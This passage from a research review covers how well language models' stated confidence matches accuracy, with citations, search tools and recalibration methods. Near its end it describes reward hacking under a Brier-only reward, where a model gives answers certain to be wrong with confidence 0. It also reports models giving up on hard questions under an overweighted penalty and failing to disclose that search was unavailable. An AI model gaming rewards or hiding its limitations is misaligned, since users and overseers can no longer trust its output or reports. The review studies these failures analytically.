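*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring whether a source supports a claim. The researchers had DeepSeek Flash write five claims about each of 20 people and state its confidence in each claim. Claude Sonnet 5 then compared the claims with the first 30,000 characters of each person's Wikipedia article, without seeing the stated confidence. The researchers chose the articles, so the test does not cover sources the model chooses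 itself.

The articles supported 83 of the 100 claims, contradicted five and gave too little evidence to judge 12. Mean confidence was 0.919 for the supported claims and 0.830 for the contradicted ones, and AUROC was 0.884. Each contradicted claim determines a fifth of the AUROC because there are only five, and one of them had a confidence of at least 0.90. The labels are also in doubt. Sonnet 5 originally marked 20 claims as contradicted, and the researchers overturned 15 of those labels after checking them by hand, but they don't describe checking the other 80 claims.

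The averages and the AUROC exclude the 12 claims with too little evidence, the ones that most resemble unsupported citations. Without those 12, Wikipedia supports 94% of the claims and mean confidence is 0.91, so DeepSeek Flash looks underconfident by 3 percentage points. Counting them as unsupported lowers the support rate to 83%, which would make the model overconfident by about 8 points if its confidence in them was similar to its confidence in the other claims.

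*Veri-R1* (2025) also found that confidence was a less reliable guide to accuracy when evidence was missing. It studied small models that search for evidence on a claim and then decide whether that evidence supports the claim, refutes it or is not enough to tell. Confidence was measured as the probability of the chosen label. For "support" and "refute", labels with a confidence above 0.95 were right more often than those below 0.85. For "not enough info", higher confidence did not consistently mean higher accuracy. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters also missed more of these cases than models with 3 billion. The confidence measured here does concern whether evidence supports a claim, but it covers all the evidence the model found rather than one cited source.

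### The same answer with a different number

Stated confidence also depends on how a researcher asks for it. Meyer and colleagues had DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 answer trivia questions, and kept 99 answers from each. They asked the models several times how likely each answer was to be right, changing only the wording. One version asked for the probability that the answer was wrong, which the researchers subtracted from 1. Confidence moved by an average of 0.04 to 0.08, and 4% to 9% of the answers crossed a threshold of 0.8. A product that hid answers below that threshold would therefore hide different ones depending on how the developer worded the request.

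DeepSeek Flash was better calibrated when it stated its confidence along with the answer (ECE 0.03) than when it judged the same answers afterwards. In the later judgments, its mean confidence was only 0.78, although 91% of the answers were correct. Agreement among repeated samples was less useful for identifying wrong answers. All three extra samples repeated the original mistake for four of DeepSeek Flash's nine wrong answers and two of Sonnet 5's eight.

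The answer key marked seven correct answers as wrong, four from DeepSeek Flash and three from Sonnet 5, which made the models look worse than they were. A confident correct answer looks like overconfidence when it is marked wrong, and the same happens when a verifier wrongly rejects a citation.

Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, studied this sensitivity on a larger scale. They tested five open models with about 7 to 9 billion parameters on four question-answering datasets, using 734 to 1,155 questions for each pairing of model and dataset, and scored whether the answers were correct. Stated confidence had a mean ECE of 0.433 and a mean AUROC of 0.702. These models were far more overconfident than the two that Meyer and colleagues tested, but their confidence was still usually higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

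In a further test, Kim and Kang supplied the answer and had the models write only the probability that it was correct. Many trivia answers have several accepted spellings or names. Replacing the first accepted answer listed with the dataset's standard one raised confidence by 0.114 on average, although both were correct. Confidence was only 0.056 higher for a correct answer than for a plausible wrong answer from another model. The wrong answer received higher confidence in 22% of these pairs and equal confidence in 46%. The models could recognize an absurd answer, since they gave the reference answer to a different question an average confidence of only 0.18.

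Token probabilities were even more sensitive to the prompt. The same answers had a mean score of 0.149 when they followed the bare question and 0.732 when they followed the prompt that had originally produced them. Using the original prompt also improved the ranking, raising AUROC from 0.568 to 0.757. A threshold chosen for one prompt may therefore be useless for another.

These experiments did not involve citations, but similar choices would arise in a system that rates its own citations. For example, the system may give a source's full name or an abbreviation, and it may rate the citation while writing the sentence or afterwards. An audit should use the same prompt and format as the product.

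Asking a model whether its references are valid may not help either. *GhostCite* (2026) describes a test in which 13 models, with online search, judged the validity of 100 bibliographic references. Half were valid, so a model that always answered "valid" would have scored 50%. The models averaged 38%, and the best scored 56%. It caught all 50 invalid references but also rejected 88% of the valid ones. The test didn't cover whether the references supported any claim, and the models gave no probabilities.

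### Calibration or discrimination?

The clearest failure is in calibration, and it is worst on the subjects models know least about. Mean confidence was about 0.91 both in Alrajeh's legal test and for the biographical claims that Wikipedia either supported or contradicted, but 62% of the legal responses were correct, compared with 94% of the biographical claims. The models and tasks differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests how a model can be well calibrated on familiar questions and badly overconfident on obscure ones, because its confidence stays high when its accuracy falls.

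Discrimination, or how well confidence separates good citations from bad ones, is harder to judge from averages. If a model gave 0.92 to every supported claim and 0.83 to every contradicted one, the gap would be only 0.09, but AUROC would be a perfect 1. Alrajeh argues that the scores in the legal test overlapped too much for any threshold to remove the fabrications without rejecting most of the correct answers. That would be a serious failure of discrimination, but the paper gives no AUROC to measure it.

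Elsewhere, discrimination ranged from modest to very good. The small open models had a mean AUROC of 0.70. On trivia, Claude Sonnet 5 reached 0.94 and DeepSeek Flash 0.96, but these two figures are based on only eight and nine errors, respectively. All of these values measure how well confidence separated correct short answers from incorrect ones.

Confidence probably distinguishes less well between cited pages that support a claim and pages that don't, because a model can be rightly sure of a fact whichever page it cites. To reflect support, its confidence would have to come from comparing the claim with the page. The *Veri-R1* results suggest that small models, at least, make this comparison least reliably when the evidence is missing.

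### Confident wording

Most products show no confidence number, so users have to judge confidence from the tone of an answer. In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues compared tone with the quality of citations in public search and deep research tools in August 2025. Of their 303 questions, 168 were debate questions, often phrased to favor one side, such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" The other 135 came from experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology.

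The method splits each answer into statements and builds two matrices with a row for each statement and a column for each source. The citation matrix records which sources each statement cites. The support matrix records which sources support it, whether or not the statement cites them. Here is an invented answer with both matrices combined.

| Statement | Source A | Source B | Source C |
|---|---|---|---|
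| The Moon is 384,400 km away. | cited, supports | supports | – |
| It orbits Earth in 27 days. | cited | supports | – |
| Its gravity raises tides. | – | – | cited, supports |
| It formed 4.5 billion years ago. | – | – | – |

Citation accuracy, or the support rate for claim–citation pairs, is the share of citations whose source supports the statement. Here it is two out of three. The second statement has a wrong citation, even though source B would support the statement. Only the last statement counts as an "unsupported statement", because none of the listed sources supports it.

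GPT-5 filled in the support matrix and rated the tone of each answer from 1 to 5. On samples of 100, its judgments correlated with human judgments at 0.72 for tone and 0.62 for support. An answer counts as "overconfident" if it presents only one side of a debate question and has a tone rating of 5. This differs from overconfidence in the calibration sense because it does not depend on whether the answer is right or whether its citations support it.

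Perplexity's search mode was overconfident in this sense on 81.6% of debate questions, and its citation accuracy was 49%. Its deep research mode was overconfident on 5.6%, and its citation accuracy was 58%. The table's third column shows how much of this came from tone. It is the second column divided by the first, which gives the share of one-sided answers that had the most confident tone.

| System | One-sided | One-sided and very confident | Very confident, if one-sided | Citation accuracy |
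|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, search | 83% | 82% | 98% | 49% |
| GPT-4.5, search | 90% | 71% | 78% | 40% |
| Bing Copilot, search | 49% | 30% | 61% | 66% |
| You.com, search | 52% | 19% | 38% | 68% |
| GPT-5, search | 70% | 16% | 24% | 31% |
| GPT-5, deep research | 55% | 15% | 28% | 79% |
| You.com, deep research | 63% | 20% | 31% | 72% |
| Perplexity, deep research | 63% | 6% | 9% | 58% |
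| Gemini, deep research | 80% | 11% | 14% | 50% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 95% | 0% | 0% | 62% |

Perplexity's deep research answers mainly sounded less certain, but were still one-sided on 63% of the debate questions. Copilot Think Deeper was one-sided even more often, but none of its answers had the most confident tone, so the audit counted none as overconfident.

A system's tone did not reliably indicate how accurate its citations were. Among the first four search tools, the two that sounded most confident had the least accurate citations. But GPT-5's search mode sounded much more cautious than GPT-4.5's, and its citation accuracy was lower, at 31%. Overconfidence was also measured only on debate questions, while citation accuracy was measured on all 303 questions. And because each answer has a single rating for tone, the audit cannot show whether a system hedges more on the statements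 that its sources fail to support.

Some of the published figures are hard to reconcile. In Perplexity's deep research mode, 97.5% of the relevant statements had no support from any listed source. But an average answer had about 30 statements and six citations, and at a citation accuracy of 58%, three or four of those citations were correct. Both figures can hold only if nearly all the correct citations belong to statements that the judge considered irrelevant to the question. For GPT-5's deep research mode, three unrelated measures are all 87.5%. The large change in Perplexity's tone is therefore more convincing than the exact rates of support.

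In an earlier test, described in Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* in March 2025, researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism counted hedges directly. They gave eight AI search tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. They chose excerpts for which a Google search returned the original article in the first three results. As in Alrajeh's test, the answer was itself a citation, and the researchers scored whether it identified the right article.

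In a test by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism, published in Columbia Journalism Review, AI search tools answered more than 60% of 1,600 queries incorrectly, with error rates from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. ChatGPT misidentified 134 articles but signaled doubt only 15 times, so at least 119 of its wrong answers (89%) included no hedge. Paid versions gave more confident wrong answers than free ones. In an earlier Tow Center test, ChatGPT gave 153 partly or wholly wrong responses and acknowledged doubt in only seven. These tools are now old, so the results are more useful as a record of how rarely early AI search tools hedged than as an estimate for current ones.

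*Verifiable by Construction* has a separate category, "strength inflation", for medical claims worded more strongly than their source. For example, a model might write that doctors "must" do something when the guideline's word is "should". A reader would mistake the stronger word for the guideline's own level of certainty.

### Tests that developers publish

Developers' recent reports on new models include tests of factual errors, but these tests do not show whether the models' confidence in their citations is calibrated. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test that reran conversations in which users had reported factual errors. GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but the test did not compare errors with stated confidence.

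Another OpenAI test, more closely related to sources, gives a model a task that would normally need a web search but makes the search tool unavailable. It counts how often the model fails to mention this in its final message. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention it ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. The newer model is more likely to disclose that it couldn't search, but this doesn't show how well it judges the sources it does find.

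Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports a test in which models answer factual questions without web search and may decline any question. The score is the share of correct answers minus the share of incorrect ones, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.57. It declined less often than the earlier Mythos 5 and gave more correct and more incorrect answers.

Declining to answer is a crude way to express low confidence, but this score doesn't measure whether a model declines at the right times. A model that got 57% right and declined the rest would score 0.57, and so would one that got 78% right and 21% wrong. A model also gains on average by answering whenever its chance of being right is above one half. If that chance is 55%, a reader who sees only the answer has no sign of the 45% chance that it is wrong.

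## Does looking up sources make models overconfident?

Searching can make a model more confident in its wrong answers, but the model usually gives fewer of them. Whether the model becomes more overconfident overall depends largely on how good the search is. Nearly all the results below again concern confidence that an answer is true, not confidence that a cited page supports it.

### A search tool and a code interpreter

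In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested how two tools affected Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model with 3 billion parameters. The tools were a search engine for factual questions and a code interpreter, which runs programs that the model writes, for math problems. The model answered from memory, then with a prompt that let it use the tool, and finally after reinforcement learning had trained it to use the tool well. The table gives its average stated confidence on the questions it got wrong in all three set-ups.

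| Questions | Tool | From memory | With tool | With tool, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Search | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 |
| HotpotQA | Search | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.967 |
| AIME 2024 | Code | 0.968 | 0.915 | 0.868 |
| AIME 2025 | Code | 0.968 | 0.904 | 0.879 |
| MATH-500 | Code | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.890 |

Confidence in wrong answers rose with search and fell with code. Xuan and colleagues report that both the rise and the fall were statistically significant between the first and last set-ups.

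More than half of each increase came with the training. On Natural Questions, the search tool alone added 0.022 and training added another 0.047. Training can't be the whole explanation, because confidence fell further after training with code. But the subject also changed to math when the tool changed to a code interpreter, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the code interpreter from the effect of using any tool on math problems. The AIME results also come from a competition with only 30 problems a year.

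The paper calls the search tool "web search", but the tool apparently searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. The trained agent's accuracies are identical to those in a later experiment that used such a copy.

### More right answers, more confident mistakes

With search and training, accuracy rose from 15.5% to 43.1% on Natural Questions and from 18.7% to 27.4% on HotpotQA. The higher accuracy is compatible with higher confidence in errors, because the table leaves out every question that search helped the model get right.

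Suppose a model answers ten questions about the Moon from memory, gets two right and is 88% confident in every answer. After searching, it gets five right and is 95% confident in every answer. It is now more confident in its five remaining mistakes, but its overconfidence has fallen from 68 percentage points to 45.

Something similar probably happened on Natural Questions. If the model was about as confident in its other answers as in these errors, it was overconfident by about 72 points when it answered from memory. After training with search, its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.53. On HotpotQA, where search corrected fewer answers, the same estimate gives 67 points from memory, and the ECE after training was 0.70. Xuan and colleagues say that search markedly worsened calibration, but their figures show this clearly only for the wrong answers.

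A reader who uses the trained agent will therefore encounter fewer errors but get little help spotting them. Its AUROC was 0.60 on both sets of questions, not far above chance.

### Why a search might raise confidence

Xuan and colleagues propose that code execution and search give the model different feedback. A faulty program often stops with an error message, while a search nearly always returns something, with no signal that the answer is wrong. They suggest that the model then treats searching as a check on its answer and mistakes words shared by the query and the results for evidence. For example, a search for the Moon's distance from Earth might return an article on tides that contains "Moon", "Earth" and "distance" but doesn't give the distance.

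This explanation is plausible, but it is conjecture. The experiment shows that confidence moved in opposite directions with the two tools, but it did not vary the feedback, the quality of the passages or the number of words the passages shared with the question.

Another possible cause is that a model justifies its earlier actions. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* suggests this for agents in general and cites a 2026 survey that found stated confidence becomes inflated as an agent accumulates more text.

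Evidence from programming fits the first of these ideas better than the second. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had models estimate whether agents built on the same model would fix software problems. GPT-5.2-Codex, which could read the finished code but not run it, estimated a 73% chance of success on average, but only 35% of the fixes worked. Telling the models to look for flaws first lowered their overconfidence by up to 15 points. When the models judged unfinished work, however, their confidence fell as the work went on. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate dropped from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, so a growing record of work doesn't always increase confidence.

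### Unhelpful and contradictory passages

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, tested the role of bad search results directly by keeping the question the same and changing the passages. They gave open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters a passage that supported the correct answer, either alone or with two others written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. The added passages supported a wrong answer, covered the right topic without answering the question, or were unrelated.

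The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over four question sets. The ranges show how much the results varied with the position of the correct passage.

| Passages | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Correct passage alone | 0.093 | 0.684 |
| With two on the same topic | 0.139–0.145 | 0.574–0.590 |
| With two irrelevant ones | 0.162–0.164 | 0.533–0.564 |
| With two contradictory ones | 0.445–0.525 | 0.431–0.599 |

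Passages that were irrelevant or merely on the same topic raised the model's average confidence, although they gave no reason for the increase. Contradictory passages did more damage, because the model gave more wrong answers while its confidence stayed about the same. One question was about the home planet of a character in *The Simpsons*. One passage gave the correct answer, Rigel VII, and the other two named different planets. Llama's response mentioned the conflict, but it chose one of the wrong planets and stated a confidence of 80%.

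The order of the passages also affected AUROC. It was 0.60 when the correct passage came last, but 0.43 when the correct passage came before the contradictory ones, meaning that the model then tended to be more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones.

A test with two wrong passages and one right one is harsh, but a single misleading passage can also do harm. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026) used only questions the models could answer correctly without retrieval. When one of three passages was misleading, the models abandoned correct answers more often, and their confidence was still noticeably inflated.

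The controlled experiment by Liu and colleagues compares good passages with bad ones but does not test models without passages. It therefore shows that bad search results hurt calibration, but not that searching is worse than answering from memory.

Irrelevant passages don't always make a model overconfident. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) tested a model instructed to answer only from the passages it received. When given three irrelevant ones, it declined to answer in all 147 runs. This caution also made the model less accurate with ordinary search results, by about six points compared with having no passages. For example, it could name the San Francisco 49ers as Colin Kaepernick's team from memory, but replied "Not enough information" when the search results didn't include that fact.

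### Search agents on hard questions

OpenAI's BrowseComp benchmark tests whether agents can find hard-to-locate facts on the web. Agents also state their confidence in each answer. Zhou, Leon and colleagues (2025) built a Chinese counterpart, *BrowseComp-ZH*, with 289 questions. They report that search increased calibration errors, matching the trend in the original benchmark. For example, DeepSeek-R1's expected calibration error rose from 59% without search to 65% with it.

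However, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy also fell with search, from 23.2% to 7.6%. If the model was overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence was its accuracy plus its ECE, or about 82% without search and 73% with it. Search seems to have lowered the model's confidence, but by less than its accuracy fell. The comparison is imperfect because the version with search was DeepSeek's consumer product, which searched only once per question.

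The other results don't show that search generally increases overconfidence. The nine search products had an average ECE of 49%, compared with 67% for the 15 models without browsing. OpenAI's deep research agent had the highest accuracy (42.9%) and the lowest ECE (9%). However, these averages compare different models. Also, a missing confidence score counts as 100% under the grading instructions, which makes a system that omits the score look more overconfident.

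Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) made a cleaner comparison in *BrowseComp-Plus* by changing only the search tool. They gave each model the same 830 questions and a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. The weaker tool, BM25, matches keywords, while the stronger one, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, compares meanings. Each arrow in the table runs from the result with the weaker tool to the result with the stronger one. The last column gives the share of citations to documents that human annotators had marked as evidence for the question.

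| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Citations to marked evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 15% → 35% | 69% → 55% | 37% → 59% |
| o3 | 49% → 63% | 13% → 17% | 87% → 92% |
| GPT-5 | 56% → 70% | 14% → 9% | 72% → 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14% → 37% | 30% → 25% | 32% → 52% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 16% → 36% | 22% → 13% | 35% → 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16% → 33% | 29% → 22% | 34% → 52% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19% → 29% | 52% → 44% | 52% → 65% |
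| gpt-oss-120B | 29% → 43% | 46% → 40% | 51% → 61% |
| Qwen3-32B | 3% → 10% | 57% → 60% | 9% → 20% |

Better search reduced calibration error for seven of the nine models. Confidence probably rose, because the error usually fell by less than accuracy rose. For GPT-4.1, accuracy rose by 21 points and calibration error fell by only 14. When GPT-4.1 could also read full documents instead of only their openings, its accuracy rose by another eight points but its calibration error barely changed, so its confidence apparently rose about as much as its accuracy.

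A model with better citations can still be worse calibrated. With the stronger tool, o3 cited documents marked as evidence more often than GPT-5 did, but o3's calibration error was nearly twice as high. The citation figures don't test whether a document supports a particular claim.

More searching did not by itself make models more overconfident. When Chen and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of gpt-oss-20B from low to high, its searches per question rose from about 2 to 24, and its calibration error with the stronger tool fell from 36% to 28%. For gpt-oss-120B, searches rose from about 2 to 18 and the error hardly changed.

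Some recent models still struggle to find evidence among irrelevant files. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave six models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, 41 questions about invented financial documents. Adding irrelevant files lowered accuracy by 4 to 18 points, depending on the model. Sánchez reports that models stated the same confidence whether they were right or wrong. Some of the study's conclusions depend on how its automatic grader scored the answers.

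### A large improvement on climate statements

The best result for search comes from a different kind of test, in which models guess how confident experts are. Reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) label many statements with their authors' confidence (low, medium, high or very high). Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, removed the labels from 300 statements and asked models to guess them. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 48.7% right without search and 89.3% with it. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved from 45.0% to 88.3%, and its tendency to guess too high a level shrank by nearly two thirds. Three people without climate expertise had scored 36.2%.

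Lacombe and colleagues conclude that access to evidence may matter more than reasoning. A simpler explanation is that the models may have copied the experts' confidence instead of working it out from the evidence. The IPCC reports are public and print the confidence label in brackets after each statement, so a search could return the original sentence together with the answer. The researchers did not test how often this happened.

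Copying the experts' stated confidence into a cited answer would keep a model from presenting a "low confidence" finding as settled. But the test measures whether a model can report the experts' confidence, not whether its confidence in its own answers is calibrated.

The same study shows that models can become overconfident without searching. Gemini 2.5 Flash overestimated the experts' confidence by an average of 6% when allowed no reasoning tokens and 21% when allowed up to 384.

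### When search helps

Search seems to help most when a source states the answer outright. On Liu and colleagues' four sets of questions, Llama 3.1 8B had an expected calibration error of 0.09 when it received only a passage that supported the correct answer, but above 0.40 when it received three passages from a real search. Recent models are often underconfident when they are given the evidence. In Sánchez's chart-reading quiz, Claude Fable 5 was right 97% of the time with an average confidence of 89%, and three other models were also underconfident. The exception was Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was right 84% of the time and 98% confident.

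Models find it harder to answer questions when they have to piece the answer together. In Sánchez's folders with irrelevant files, they got 92% to 100% of questions right when the answer took two linked look-ups, but 38% to 71% when it took five. Forecasting is harder still in this respect, because no page can state the outcome yet.

Good retrieval also limits how overconfident a model can be. Xuan and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter agent. On SimpleQA Verified, a set of short factual questions, it was right 35% of the time with the old copy of Wikipedia, and its ECE was 0.61. With live web search it was right 76% of the time, so its average confidence could exceed its accuracy by at most 24 points, even if it were certain of every answer. GPT-4.1 was right 93% of the time when Chen and colleagues gave it all the marked evidence, so its average confidence could be at most about seven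 points too high.

Model size explains less. A 7-billion-parameter agent from the same experiments had a lower ECE on Natural Questions than the 3-billion-parameter one (0.36 against 0.53), but only because it was right more often. Both had an average confidence of about 0.96 or 0.97. In the BrowseComp-Plus tests, gpt-oss-20B at high effort had a calibration error of 28%, compared with 40% for the larger gpt-oss-120B.

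Training probably matters more than size. GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 come from the same company and used the same search tool, but GPT-5 had a calibration error of 9% and GPT-4.1 had one of 55%. GPT-5 also searched about 22 times per question, compared with about nine for GPT-4.1. In the DeepTRACE audit, answers from Perplexity's deep research mode likewise sounded far less certain than those from its ordinary search. Several things differ in each comparison, so we can't tell whether the extra searching, the longer reasoning or the training made the difference.

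## How can a model's stated confidence be corrected?

A developer can use past cases with known outcomes to adjust a model's stated confidence after the model produces it, or train the model to state better-calibrated confidence. Researchers have applied both approaches almost entirely to confidence that an answer is true. The same mathematics applies to confidence that a source supports a claim, but the labels are harder to get.

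### Adjusting the numbers afterwards

Recalibration replaces each stated confidence c with a corrected value ĉ. For citations, a researcher would collect pairs of claims and sources, read each source to check whether it supports its claim, and fit a curve that maps stated confidence to the observed rate of support. Four kinds of curve are common.

Histogram binning sorts the citations into bins and gives every citation the support rate of its bin:

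ĉ = s̄_b for every c in bin b.

Isotonic regression needs no bins. Among all functions f that never fall as confidence rises, it picks the one that minimizes

Σᵢ (f(cᵢ) − sᵢ)²,

where sᵢ is the outcome, coded as in the Brier score. The result is a staircase, and the data determine where the steps fall.

Platt scaling and temperature scaling fit smooth curves. Both use the logarithm of the odds, logit(c) = ln(c / (1 − c)), and the function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which turns the result back into a probability:

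Platt scaling: ĉ = σ(a × logit(c) + b)

Temperature scaling: ĉ = σ(logit(c) / T)

A temperature T above 1 pulls every score toward 0.50. Platt scaling can do the same with a small a, and can also shift all the scores up or down with b. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) notes that temperature scaling lacks this shift. As a result, no temperature can move an overconfident model's score from above 0.50 to below it.

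The next table shows the four methods applied to the invented batch of 100 citations. Platt scaling (a = 0.69, b = −0.62) and temperature scaling (T = 2.4) use their best-fitting values.

| Stated confidence | Binning or isotonic | Platt | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| **Brier score** (0.231 before) | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.205 |
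| **AUROC** (0.68 before) | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 |

Binning removes the miscalibration term of 0.031 from the Brier score. Isotonic regression gives the same values because the support rates already rise with confidence. Temperature scaling does slightly worse because it leaves the lowest-confidence group at a confidence of 0.54, although only 40% of those citations are supported.

These Brier scores are too optimistic because the corrections were fitted to the same citations. The corrected value of 0.40 is based on 20 citations and has a standard error of 0.11, so the true rate could easily be 0.30 or 0.50. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* requires at least ten cases per bin for histogram binning, and warns that isotonic regression has no such minimum. Platt scaling estimates only two numbers, so it is usually safer when there are few labels.

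With enough data, the choice of curve often matters little. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) found that replacing Platt scaling with binning or isotonic regression changed the expected calibration error (ECE) by only 0.01 to 0.03, while temperature scaling was generally ineffective. Temperature scaling worked better in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026), where fitting a temperature of 2.37 to the token probabilities of Llama 3.1 8B on a set of math problems cut ECE by 85%, to 0.09. Isotonic regression cut it by 90%. Both studies concern whether the model's output is correct.

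Recalibration also works on scores from an outside checker. In *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026), software checks a model's claims and reports the share that pass. The paper treats this share as the probability that the model's main claim is correct. On 484 test items, Platt scaling lowered the share's ECE from 0.111 to 0.060. On a larger set of items, the uncorrected share was better calibrated than the models' stated confidence (0.093 against 0.139).

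### Why the bad citations stay hidden

In the invented batch, the correction lowers the scores of ten unsupported citations from 0.95 to 0.80, but they still share a score with the same 40 supported ones. A reader who checks the 20 lowest-scored citations will find the same 12 unsupported ones as before. The corrected scores give her a better estimate of how many to expect, because the original scores implied only eight. They don't help her find any of the other 22 unsupported citations.

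A correction that always rises with the stated confidence keeps the citations in the same order, so it leaves AUROC unchanged. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* fitted Platt curves to 22 combinations of model and task, and all of them rose with confidence. Isotonic regression can lose information because each flat step gives different scores the same value. Histogram binning can change the order only of whole bins, which happens when a bin with higher confidence has a lower support rate.

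Scores bunched near the top are especially hard to correct. *Let's Think in Two Steps* (2025) tested Platt scaling and isotonic regression on multimodal models used as verifiers. These models had given most cases nearly the same high score. Neither method helped much, because both map identical scores to the same corrected value.

A correction can separate cases with the same confidence score if it uses more information than the score itself. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* did this for decisions with 11 or more options, where the model's median confidence in its choice was 0.999. Platt scaling, which uses only that score, would turn every 0.999 into about 0.78. Temperature scaling gave most of the decisions a confidence between 0.41 and 0.93, because it also used the probabilities the model had assigned to the other options. For a citation, the extra information would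 have to come from the source, such as how closely its text matches the claim.

### When the topic or the support rate changes

A correction learned on one set of citations can fail on another, even if the confidence scores separate good citations from bad ones just as well. Suppose the assistant in the example moves to a subject in which only 33% of its citations are supported, instead of 66%. The odds that a citation with a given score is supported then change by a constant factor:

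new odds = old odds × (0.33 / 0.67) / (0.66 / 0.34) ≈ old odds × 0.25.

For citations with a corrected confidence of 0.80, the odds of being supported fall from 4:1 to about 1:1, so only 50% are supported. The support rates at 0.60 and 0.40 fall to 28% and 14%. Overall, the corrected assistant is overconfident by 29 percentage points, although its AUROC is still 0.68.

This failure is easy to repair. Multiplying the odds by a constant shifts the logit by a constant, so a developer would only need to estimate the new support rate and change b in Platt scaling. If the scores also separate supported from unsupported citations less well on the new subject, the developer needs to fit a new curve to new labels. The right curve may also depend on how long the system searches, since support rates in the audit by Onweller and colleagues fell as the limit on tool calls rose.

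Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, measured the problem for true and false answers. They fitted curves on TriviaQA, where Qwen3-14B answered 73% of questions correctly, and applied them unchanged to three harder sets of factual questions, where its accuracy averaged 26%.

| | ECE on TriviaQA | ECE on the other sets |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.178 | 0.542 |
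| After Platt scaling | 0.047 | 0.294 |
| After isotonic regression | 0.013 | 0.274 |

A correction fitted on one dataset and applied to another was still much better than none. Isotonic regression was nearly perfect on TriviaQA, but its error was 20 times as large elsewhere, so testing on TriviaQA alone would have missed the problem. AUROC was 0.83 on TriviaQA and about 0.71 on the other datasets, with or without correction, so simply shifting the confidence scores would not have been enough.

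Xi and colleagues then trained a linear probe, a simple formula that estimates the probability that an answer is correct from the model's internal activations just before it. On EntityQuestions, one of the harder sets, the probe had an ECE of 0.014, compared with 0.529 for stated confidence. Ordinary users can't read activations, so the researchers sampled responses from the model, replaced the confidence numbers in them with the probe's scores, and trained a model on the edited text. On the three harder sets, the trained model's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.113 and an AUROC of 0.78.

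The probe can miss errors that the model makes consistently. On multiple-choice questions where the model chose the same wrong answer regardless of the order of the options, the probe gave that answer an average score of 0.67. The probe was also much better at identifying which questions the model could answer than at telling right from wrong answers to the same question. A probe like this would probably not help with citations, because it measures what the model knows and not what the cited page contains.

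### Rewards for honest confidence

Reinforcement learning gives a model a reward for each response and makes highly rewarded behavior more likely. If the reward depends only on whether the answer is correct, a lucky guess stated with certainty receives the same reward as a well-founded answer.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a Brier penalty for miscalibrated confidence. They call the method RLCR, for "reinforcement learning with calibration rewards". If A is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, the reward is

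R = A − (q − A)².

Suppose the answer has a probability p of being correct. The expected reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)².

As with the Brier score alone, the model does best by reporting its confidence honestly, q = p. Its expected reward is then p², which grows with p, so it also does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct.

The separate reward for correctness is essential. With the Brier penalty alone, an answer with probability p of being correct earns an expected reward of at most −p(1 − p), and a model can raise this to zero by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, trained a small Qwen2.5 model with only the Brier penalty, and its accuracy fell to almost zero on all four sets of questions.

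A penalty that is too heavy causes a subtler version of this failure. If the Brier term counts double, an attempt with honestly stated confidence has an expected reward of 2p² − p, where p is the probability that the answer is correct. This is negative when p is below one half, so the model earns more reward by giving up on hard questions. Tan and colleagues found this pattern on a version of HotpotQA with some of the evidence removed. With the double weight, accuracy was 53% on easy questions and 10% on hard ones, compared with 63% and 21% under a reward for correctness alone. The model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. With the normal weight, accuracy hardly changed.

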